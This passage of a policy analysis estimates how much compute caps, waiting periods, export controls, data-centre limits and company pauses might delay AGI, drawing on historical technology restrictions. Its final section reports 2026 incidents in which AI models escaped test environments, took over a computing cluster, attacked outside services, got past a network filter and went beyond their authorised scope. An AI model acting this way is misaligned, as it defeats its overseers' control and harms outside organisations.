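Suppose that halving compute growth halves the old part of Anthropic's progress and doesn't affect the new part. If the earlier pace is 1, the pace falls from 2 to 1.5. The 13.5 months in the example above become 18 instead of 27, so the delay is 4.5 months instead of 13.5. The real delay would probably be longer, because the AI systems that do research also need chips, and a company with less compute has to run fewer of them or take chips away from experiments.

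A compute restriction could fail altogether if AI progress can accelerate without new chips, which people in the field call a software-only singularity. When AI systems do the research, a better algorithm lets the same chips do more research, which leads to further algorithms. Progress accelerates if this feedback loop is strong enough. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that such loops could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

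A software-only singularity needs the strength of the loop to be above 1. In the appendix to the compute model, labour supplies 67% of the input to research and compute supplies the rest. If AI does all the labour, and doubling A doubles the amount of it, the strength is 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64. Below 1, algorithmic progress still slows down if compute stops growing, and halving compute growth still halves progress eventually. But better algorithms might make AI researchers cleverer as well as cheaper. If doubling A tripled the useful labour, the strength would be 1.01, and a limit on compute growth might no longer slow AI for long. The figures behind this are rough estimates for one company, so we can't tell from them whether the strength is above or below 1.

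### Cheap discoveries

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic and concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He listed 36 algorithmic innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers used for each. Even if regulators had capped operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or hardware at eight H100s, researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations.

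Some of these discoveries took very little computation. The transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, was first trained on a single machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model.

A cap on the number of chips can stop research that a cap on operations would allow. Researchers performed hardly any operations to develop ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, but they needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so a cap of eight would have stopped them.

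Barnett contradicts Whitfill, Snodin and Becker less than it seems, partly because they measure different things. Barnett counts the compute in published experiments that worked. He acknowledges that his figures leave out the many experiments that fail and the work of checking that a promising idea still works in a large model. If only one idea in a hundred works out, finding it takes a hundred times the compute reported in the published paper. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's compute model starts from everything a company spends on research and training, including the failures.

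Barnett also counts innovations without weighting them by how much each contributed. A strict cap would have prevented much more than half of the progress if the half that needed more compute produced most of the gains, and much less if the other half did. His list leaves out discoveries that companies kept to themselves and everything companies do to a model after its initial training. Researchers with less compute would also probably use it more carefully, which would make caps less effective than his figures suggest.

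Even if he is right about algorithms, limiting compute growth would still slow AI, because companies couldn't scale up training as fast. In the compute model, a little over half of progress comes from training compute and the rest from algorithms. If compute growth halved and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow by about 26%. AI would then take about 18 months to reach one-month tasks, nearly 5 months longer than without the limit.

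Barnett's finding matters most for fixed caps that are meant to last. He cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Suppose a government caps training compute at a hundredth of what a dangerous system needs today. After 4.2 years, companies could build that system without breaking the cap. If the cap also halved the rate of algorithmic progress, it would hold for 8.4 years, and with no algorithmic progress it would hold indefinitely.

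The number of operations used per algorithmic innovation has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year if we exclude innovations that took almost no computation. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level may slow algorithmic progress. Such caps would be strict, at a tenth to a hundredth of what companies used for frontier models in 2025.

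### The waiting period

Amodei's proposal targets the feedback loop directly. He describes AI's role in building AI as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for tasks like writing code to filter data. At the other, future models might build their successors without humans being involved or even understanding how. He wants to use the waiting period to draw a legal line somewhere in between. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, but an agency could make it much longer. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which Amodei thinks is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

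The cost of a wait depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose it makes research 20% faster than the previous model does, and the wait is 75 days. In those 75 days, the company does work that would have taken 75 / 1.2 = 62.5 days with the new model. It loses 12.5 days. In general:

*days lost = length of wait × (1 − 1 / speed-up)*

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 75-day wait | Nine-month wait |
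|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 12.5 days | 45 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 25 days | 90 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 37.5 days | 135 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 60 days | 216 days |

However good a new model is, a company can't lose more days than the wait lasts, but the losses add up over generations. If five generations each speed up research by 20%, research becomes about 2.5 times as fast overall, and a company facing a 75-day wait each time loses 62.5 days in total. It would lose only 45 days if a single model gave the same overall speed-up. With many small improvements, the total loss is roughly the length of the wait times the natural logarithm of the overall speed-up. For a fivefold speed-up and a 75-day wait, that is about 120 days, or four months.

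Lifland's much more detailed model gives similar results. He estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the white-collar work milestone mentioned earlier by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, kept in place throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The total delay in his model is therefore between one and two times the length of the wait. He supports the proposal but would make the wait longer.

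Amodei's rule, unlike the one Lifland modelled, covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company that released a series of models, each just below that threshold, might never have to wait. This matters because new models already arrive more often than every 75 days. METR found that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

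It's hard to say which row of the table fits today's models. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If a line of code is worth as much as before, METR calculates that each researcher gets more than twice as much done. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, for example, a standard economic model puts the gain at 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Anthropic's employees guessed 12 times in informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence. These estimates compare working with AI to working without it, but a waiting period only removes the newest model's advantage over the previous one.

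A total ban on using AI in AI research would remove all of the speedup that comes from AI. If Anthropic is working at twice its earlier pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a ban would reduce the pace from 2 to 1.2, or by 40%. Each year of the ban would delay the company by almost five months. The reduction would be 18% with METR's low figure of 1.3 times the earlier pace and 53% with its high figure of 3 times.

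The AI Futures Project likes limits of this kind partly because they would cause more delay if AI research speeds up a lot. People who doubt this will happen may not object, since they would expect the limits to barely slow anything. The group's minimums for customer use and safety research would cause most of their delay at relatively low levels of capability, when the group thinks extra time is less valuable. But to enforce a limit on AI researchers, auditors would have to decide what counts as helping with AI research, which is much harder than counting chips, particularly if the law exempts safety work.

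### Licences and bans

The delay from a licence tied to capability depends on when companies can meet its safety standard, so nobody can give a general figure. A company that meets the standard in time faces no delay, but if nobody knows how to meet it, the delay lasts until somebody does or the government drops the requirement.

An example from the AI Futures Project shows why it can be unclear whether a licence would slow AI. The group imagines that going from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly. In the example, regulation could reduce that risk to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group says, each would be allowed to run a risk of roughly 1% a month. At that rate, their combined risk would reach 40% after 17 months, about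 as long as development takes at full speed. The licence would therefore make each month of development much safer without necessarily making development take longer. If development took three years instead, the monthly limit would have to be about half as high to keep the total risk at 40%.

Amodei would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, while Lifland prefers caps on the compute they use for AI research. For a funder who wants delay specifically, caps have the advantage that auditors can check compute without judging how dangerous a model is. The AI Futures Project itself considers a well-run system of risk limits the better policy overall, but thinks it would take more preparation and be easier to get wrong.

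How long a ban would delay AGI depends on what it bans. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If the bill defines "superintelligent" as well above human ability, companies could build AGI on schedule and still comply.

The AI Futures Project thinks US rules alone could delay AI by at most a year or so because of competition from China, while an international agreement could delay it by years or even decades. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's own plan for such an agreement would delay superintelligence to 2040.

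## Have governments delayed other technologies?

Governments have restricted many technologies for safety or moral reasons, and some of those restrictions are old enough for us to see their effects. In one case, researchers measured the effect against a comparison group. In the others, we can at least bound the length of the delay.

### Embryonic stem cells

In 1998, James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them required destroying embryos, so the work was controversial from the start. In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with money from states, companies or private donors. The policy lasted until March 2009.

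To estimate what US scientists would have produced without it, *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compares stem cell research with RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. US scientists had pioneered both in 1998, and both had spread abroad at similar rates before 2001. The techniques are so different that researchers couldn't easily move from one field to the other. The study starts from 16 early stem cell papers and 51 early RNA interference papers, and counts the later papers that cited them each year up to 2007. If US citations fell behind foreign ones for the stem cell papers but not for the RNA interference papers, something specific to US stem cell research must have changed.

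US output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002–2003 and 29% below in 2004–2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

A project takes six months to a year to produce a paper, so the policy announced in August can't have caused much of that year's drop. Furman, Murray and Stern think the 2000 election also mattered, because the new administration put a hold on grant applications that the old one had invited. Scientists may therefore have reacted to uncertainty about the rules as well as to the rules.

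Output at the 25 top-ranked US universities returned almost to normal after 2003, but other US institutions recovered only partly. Top universities found it easier to raise private money. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute, for example, was founded in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists without such backing struggled more because they needed a separate laboratory for any work that federal grants couldn't support. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute says in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field. Other scientists worked with foreign partners, and papers with both US and foreign authors fell behind only in 2001.

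Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, conclude that the policy had no significant overall effect after a brief lag. They counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells up to 2010. US scientists contributed 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference and higher than the 29% in other stem cell research. But only 42 of the papers appeared in the first five years, so these totals mostly reflect the later years, when the earlier study also found a recovery. The totals also give the US full credit for papers with foreign co-authors, which made up almost 30% of its output.

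State governments also helped, providing $250 million in 2007 alone. Output rose steeply in the states that began paying in 2005–2006 and fell in those that never paid. But this money can't have started the recovery, because Furman and colleagues find that output was already rising in 2004.

Neither study converts the lost output into a delay, but we can make a rough upper estimate. If the US would otherwise have done the same amount of work every year, the shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 add up to 2.9 years of US work. The US does about a third of the world's work in this field, so if nobody abroad took up any of the lost work, the field lost about one year. Some of the work did move abroad, so the true figure is probably lower. The recovery returned research to its normal pace but didn't make up the lost work.

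Restrictions on the research itself had a larger effect than limits on who could pay for it. Vakili and colleagues identify ten countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, where laws or cultural norms constrained research on embryonic stem cells. These countries produced 28% of papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on embryonic ones. Countries with permissive rules produced 43% and 54%, respectively. Judging by their share of other stem cell papers, the constrained countries lost more than half of their expected share of embryonic ones, mostly to permissive countries. Because these figures are shares of a total, they don't show whether the world did less of this research overall.

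### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for instance, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The voluntary moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with graded safety precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in 1976.

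Some of the work then moved abroad, as when a Harvard team flew to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England in 1978 for its experiments on the human insulin gene. Competitors working with the new company Genentech got bacteria to make human insulin the same year, using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines restricted less. US regulators approved the product in 1982. Since the moratorium covered only some experiments, it probably delayed the field by well under seven months. The guidelines may have caused more delay because they lasted much longer.

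The second pause was on gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10. In December 2017, the government lifted the pause and introduced case-by-case review. At most 11 of the original projects therefore stopped for the full 38 months. Laboratories with private or foreign funding could continue, so the delay to the field was probably much shorter than the pause.

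### Nuclear power

The longest of these delays is in nuclear power. The US never banned it and still gets about a fifth of its electricity from it. But from the late 1960s, regulators made the safety rules steadily stricter, sometimes while plants were under construction. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost 9 times as much. No US reactor begun from 1979 through 2012 has entered service.

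Government support hasn't brought reactor construction back to its old pace. Subsidies passed in 2005 led companies to start building four new reactors, according to AIER (2026), a free-market think tank. The companies abandoned two during construction, and the other two entered service in 2023 and 2024, late and far over budget.

Italy and Germany rejected nuclear power outright. Italy closed its four plants by 1990 after a referendum, and in 2011, 94% of voters rejected a return to nuclear power. Germany started building its last plant no later than 1982, decided in 2011 to close its existing plants, and finished closing them in April 2023.

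These countries gave up a lot by limiting nuclear power. AI Impacts estimates that if the US had cheaper nuclear power and used it to replace coal for a fifth of its electricity, Americans would save about $16 billion a year, or 4% of their electricity spending, and air pollution would kill about 20,000 fewer people. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, costs would hardly change and about 2,000 fewer people would die. For Germany, the case study cites an estimate that closing half the nuclear plants added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, plus 1,100 deaths, for a benefit of $0.2 billion.

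Other countries kept building reactors. France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and China and India are each building at least ten reactors. This matters more for delaying AGI than the length of the gap in any one country, because AGI arrives when the first developer builds it. Nuclear power had already existed for years when these restrictions began, so they delayed its use rather than its invention.

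However, restricting use did slow improvement. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains that until around 1970, plants got cheaper by a constant fraction with every doubling of capacity. When companies built fewer plants, they learned less about building them cheaply and safely, and high costs then discouraged further building. A similar restriction on AI products might deprive companies of some revenue and user feedback, but they could still keep improving their models in private.

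### What a funder could have bought

A funder can pay for organised advocacy, but accidents happen on their own, and money has only indirect effects on costs and public opinion. All four mattered in some of these cases:

| Case | Organised advocacy | Accidents | Cost | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells | Opponents of destroying embryos, against scientists and patients' groups | None | Separate laboratories | Divided |
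| Recombinant DNA | A small group of leading scientists | None | Special containment | Followed the scientists' warning |
| Gain-of-function | Scientists who opposed the experiments | Safety lapses at US government laboratories in 2014 | Minor | Minor |
| Nuclear power, US | Local protests that grew into national groups | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Main obstacle | Hostile for a long time, now more favourable |
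| Nuclear power, Italy and Germany | Protest movements and, in Germany, the Green Party | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima, 2011 | Higher, but not decisive | Decisive |

The German case best illustrates how advocacy and accidents combine. Protests against a single planned nuclear plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement and a political party, the Greens. The party joined the government in 1998 and secured a slow phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government later reversed. After the Fukushima accident and the mass protests that followed, the same Merkel government decided to close the plants. Advocacy hadn't been enough to make the first phase-out last, and the accident alone probably wouldn't have closed the plants, since France kept its reactors after Fukushima.

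In the US, the decline can't have started with an accident, because construction of the last reactor of that era began before Three Mile Island. It is also unclear how much activists contributed. They blocked some plants, starting with one at Bodega Bay in California in the 1960s, but never won a national ban. AI Impacts can't tell whether activists deliberately drove up costs through regulation or whether the regulator's own incentives were responsible. Regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well, so they may tighten rules without much outside pressure. A funder who attributes the whole 35-year gap to advocacy would overestimate what a grant can achieve.

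Public support for nuclear power has since grown. A commentary in Fortune (2023) cites a Gallup poll in which 55% of Americans supported it, the highest figure in a decade. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes how technology companies now want new plants for their data centres. But a change in opinion doesn't bring back low construction costs or the engineers who knew how to build plants cheaply.

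After opponents of stem cell research won a limit on federal funding, philanthropists who supported the research paid for some of it themselves. A funder who wins a restriction on AI should expect companies and investors to look for similar ways around it, with far more money.

### Do societies often give up valuable technologies?

Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people slow technologies down all the time, often with more caution than they need. She is replying to people who dismiss slowing AI because they think valuable technologies are unstoppable. Her examples include the recombinant DNA moratorium, genetically modified food, geoengineering and many kinds of medical research. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people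 a year worldwide.

Human cloning and genetic enhancement may be her most relevant examples, because a country that pursued them might gain an advantage over its rivals. Hardly any country pursues them, and as far as she knows, countries never explicitly agreed not to. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. Her list consists of guesses about which technologies had substantial value, and she doesn't estimate how long most of the delays lasted.

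AI Impacts, where Grace works, has looked more closely at three cases, which it lists in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: nuclear power, human challenge trials and geoengineering. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Geoengineering, meaning deliberate interventions to cool the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, but opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments.

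The main objection is that nobody could have captured most of these gains. A company that builds a nuclear reactor can't charge people for the cleaner air. Pfizer might have earned little extra by finishing its vaccine a month earlier. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases involved strong temptation, and expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI by early 2023, when AI companies earned far less than they do now.

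AI's military value is another reason to doubt the comparison. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states have also given up technologies with obvious strategic value, including most of the 30 or so nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. That makes nuclear weapons better evidence than cloning. But many of those states had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and the two superpowers, the US and the Soviet Union, built tens of thousands of warheads. The US and China lead in AI, so their incentives are closer to those of the superpowers than to those of the states that stopped.

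Grace's argument refutes the claim that restraint is impossible or unheard-of, but it is much weaker evidence that restraint is likely when companies expect to get rich and governments expect to gain power over their rivals.

We also can't use these cases to estimate how often restriction works, because failed attempts are less likely to be included. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody resisted a technology, which excludes failed attempts to restrict one. Failed attempts also leave fewer records. Historians write about the Asilomar conference, but few people remember a bill that died in committee or an unanswered petition. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need investigation. Even if all of them were successes, the success rate would be 80% if there had been 200 attempts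 in total and about 3% if there had been 5,000.

An opposite bias makes restraint look rarer than it was. Maas notes that people forget technologies that nobody built, and often assume afterwards that they would never have worked. But some supposed cases of restraint are technologies that didn't work well enough. Electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 20th century, and Maas suggests that buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation.

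A funder calculating expected delay can therefore use these cases to estimate roughly how long a restriction might delay a technology, but not how likely a campaign is to get one adopted.

### Which delays lasted

Five or so cases are too few to establish what makes a delay last, but the restrictions with the longest effects covered the activity itself, whoever paid for it. A Harvard biologist could get around the limits on stem cell funding by finding a private donor, but an Italian company couldn't get around the ban on nuclear power that way. A cap on a company's computing power would resemble the nuclear ban, while a condition on government research grants would resemble the stem cell limits.

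Regulators' ability to see what people were doing also mattered. A nuclear reactor is hard to hide, or to move to another country when the rules change, whereas a biologist can move an experiment. AI falls in between. Frontier developers need large data centres, which inspectors can find, but AI Impacts notes that it may be hard to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine.

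Delays lasted longer where people had an acceptable substitute. Utilities that gave up on nuclear power could burn coal or gas and still make money. Scientists who wanted new embryonic stem cells thought the approved lines were much less useful, so they had a strong reason to find other funding. An AI company barred from building more capable models could still sell its existing ones. That might make a restriction easier to accept, but only if the company's competitors faced the same limit.

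Finally, the lasting delays continued by default unless someone acted to end them. In Italy, ending the restriction required a government to push for new reactors and voters to accept them. In the US, a company had to take on enormous costs under rules that might change again before it finished. By contrast, the pause on gain-of-function research was temporary from the start, and the DNA moratorium asked scientists to wait only until they had agreed on precautions. Even a delay that continues by default can end quickly if it rests on an informal norm. Scientists largely avoided research on geoengineering for about three decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

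## Have restrictions or pauses slowed AI so far?

Governments have been restricting AI since 2022, and in 2026 AI companies began to pause some of their own work. As with the stem cell policy, we can ask what would have happened without each restriction or pause. No AI case has a comparison as good as RNA interference was for stem cell research, and some have none.

### Export controls

The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The US and its allies also keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. The US now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of these controls, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

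Chinese AI models trailed American ones by seven months on average up to December 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's capabilities index combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and counts the time since the best American model was last at that level or lower, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, the gap was about eight months, because no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which came out that April.

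Epoch dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The seven-month gap doesn't show how much the controls slowed Chinese companies, because the index starts in January 2023, when the controls were already in force. The controls could explain none of the gap, if Chinese companies were already seven months behind in 2022 and would have stayed there, or all of it, if they would otherwise have caught up by now.

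The Institute for Progress estimated how large a lead the American advantage in compute should produce. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that should put the US 13 months ahead. Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

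A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute gap is worth about 3.25 months:

*lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute gap)*

By this rule, distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would, and 80,000 Hours describes it the same way.

These figures are uncertain. An August report by IFP put the compute advantage at 10-fold, the lead at 8 months and the gain from stopping distillation at another 7, citing an industry estimate. That makes 15 months from a smaller advantage in compute, or 4.5 months per doubling. The evidence on distillation is also thin. The 6.5-month figure rests partly on experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that in one experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples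 from DeepSeek's best model. A small model's gain on mathematics is weak evidence of how far a large model can catch up with the American frontier. When Anthropic reported how three Chinese companies had used its models, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* called the likely impact "very mixed". Brookings points out that Chinese laboratories have also published innovations of their own.

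### How much of the gap did the controls cause?

Chinese companies would have less compute than American ones even if they could buy any chip, because they have less money. The six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. The table uses the 3.25-month rule to show how the answer depends on what the gap would have been without restrictions.

| Compute gap without controls | Compute gap now | Factor due to controls | Lag due to controls |
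|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16-fold | 16 | 13 months |
| 4-fold | 16-fold | 4 | 6.5 months |
| 10-fold | 16-fold | 1.6 | about 2 months |

The top row is hard to believe given the difference in revenue. The AI Futures Project's figures give some support to the other two rows. It cites reports that Chinese companies spent about four times less than US companies on AI chips in 2025, which fits the middle row if the controls didn't affect how much they spent. It also estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If that were their only effect, a company with a fixed budget would get 1.6 times less compute, as in the bottom row. But the controls probably also reduced spending, since there were fewer good chips to buy, so the true factor is likely above 1.6.

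A range of two to seven months therefore seems reasonable, before allowing for distillation. If distillation recovers half of any lead, the range falls to one to three and a half months. But IFP notes that a small model learns less from a large American one, so the controls may also make distillation less useful.

Small staffs and low salaries also hold Chinese companies back. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Qian still considers advanced chips and memory the main constraint. A shortage of chips also makes hiring harder, because researchers want to run experiments.

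### Leaks

The controls would have caused a longer lag if China had not kept getting American chips. According to IFP, the US advantage is 50- to 100-fold in producing compute but only 10-fold in access to it. By the rule of 3.25 months per doubling of compute, the difference amounts to 8 to 11 months of lag.

In the largest known leak, described in Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Together they provide about as much computing power as a million H100s, while smuggling cases typically involve tens of thousands of chips. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where their company had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried the training data in suitcases, with 15 hard drives in each, and planned to fly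 home with the finished model.

The Chinese government caused some of China's compute shortage itself. When the US approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, the Chinese government told companies there to hold off on buying it, in order to protect the domestic chip industry. That part of the shortage can't be credited to American controls.

The effect of closing a loophole is easier to measure than the effect of export controls as a whole, because we know when it happened. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. This shows that enforcement can stop shipments, but users in China can still rent servers that stay in Malaysia. In autumn 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting too. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall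 behind* cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu then delayed its releases because it lacked advanced chips, and that data centres in the region had unused capacity. It suggests that Chinese models' lag, currently three to six months, might grow to nine.

This is probably the clearest sign so far of a restriction delaying particular AI models. Even if the gap does reach nine months, that alone won't show how much of the delay came from the rental rules, because American companies were making distillation harder at about the same time. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data harvested from its models by 90–99%.

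For a funder who wants to delay AGI, the controls may even be counterproductive. 80,000 Hours points out that a chip that doesn't go to China doesn't go to waste, because someone else buys it, usually an American customer. If chip factories are already producing all they can, the controls move compute from the followers to the leaders. They may therefore have brought AGI slightly closer, even while they delayed Chinese AI by months. (They might still help with a later slowdown, by giving the US a larger lead to spend.)

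### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Internet searches for ways around the block increased, as did use of Tor, software that hides a user's location.

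The drop of one half is suspiciously large for a tool that was four months old. A later paper by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used data on more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. So the ban disrupted some people's work for a few days, and it isn't clear that the average programmer lost much.

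It can't have delayed AGI noticeably, since it applied to customers in one country and OpenAI could go on training models in another. But it shows how quickly people get round a rule on using AI when they only need a different internet connection. A ban on using AI for AI research would be harder to evade, because it would apply to a few companies that auditors can visit.

### Limits on data centres

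Limits on data centres restrict an input that frontier companies need. Residents usually support these limits because of electricity prices, water, noise or land rather than to slow AI, but their reasons don't change the effect on compute.

Most available figures are in dollars. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the US, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. These sums overstate the loss of AI compute because they include data centres for ordinary cloud services, and because a company that loses one site often builds on another. To measure that loss, we would need to know how many megawatts opened late or not at all nationwide, and how many of them were meant for AI.

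A pause in one country can move data centre construction to its neighbours. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and didn't start again until 2022. Much of the building moved across the border to Johor in Malaysia, where Chinese companies now rent American chips.

Texas paused approvals in August 2026, which affects data centres that would have opened months or years later, not the ones where companies are training models now. Any effect on AI should therefore appear well after 2026, and only if developers can't find power elsewhere. Suppose a state holds up 1,000 megawatts for six months, and developers replace 800 of them in other states without delay. For those six months, the country has 200 megawatts less than planned. That is 1% of a 20,000-megawatt fleet, less than a company might lose to a late delivery of chips.

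Developers could not avoid a national ban by moving elsewhere in the country. IFP opposes a recently proposed ban on AI data centres because it would slow research but also prevent people from using the same computers to solve other problems. Even a complete ban on new construction would leave existing data centres running, and companies could shift their compute from serving customers to research.

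### The company pauses of 2026

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment in which the company was testing them, took over one of its computing clusters and attacked outside services. Among the targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several pauses followed in the next few months:

| Pause | Trigger | End |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning meant for deployment, and its largest planned training run of that kind | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks for the first; 28 August for the large run |
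| OpenAI, September: training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | An agent that got past a network filter | When OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Open |
| Anthropic, November: pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment, with no incident | January 2027 at the earliest |

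Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, usually after the model has learned from a huge body of text (pretraining). OpenAI gave the dates of the August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run, so the pause did not keep new models off the market for long.

Reports disagree about what prompted the second pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connects it with incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI set a condition for resuming but no date, and only OpenAI can say whether it has met the condition.

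In the GPT-6.1 case, described in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI held back only the release of a finished model. Unreleased models can still do useful work. In early October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one.

Other companies also paused training or delayed releases. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Anthropic had also kept Mythos, its most capable model at the time, from general release between February and June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month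 lead as a result. As with GPT-6.1, research inside the company could continue.

### Anthropic's six weeks

The postponement Amodei announced on 30 November is the only one on the list not prompted by an incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January, and Amodei says it will postpone further if necessary.

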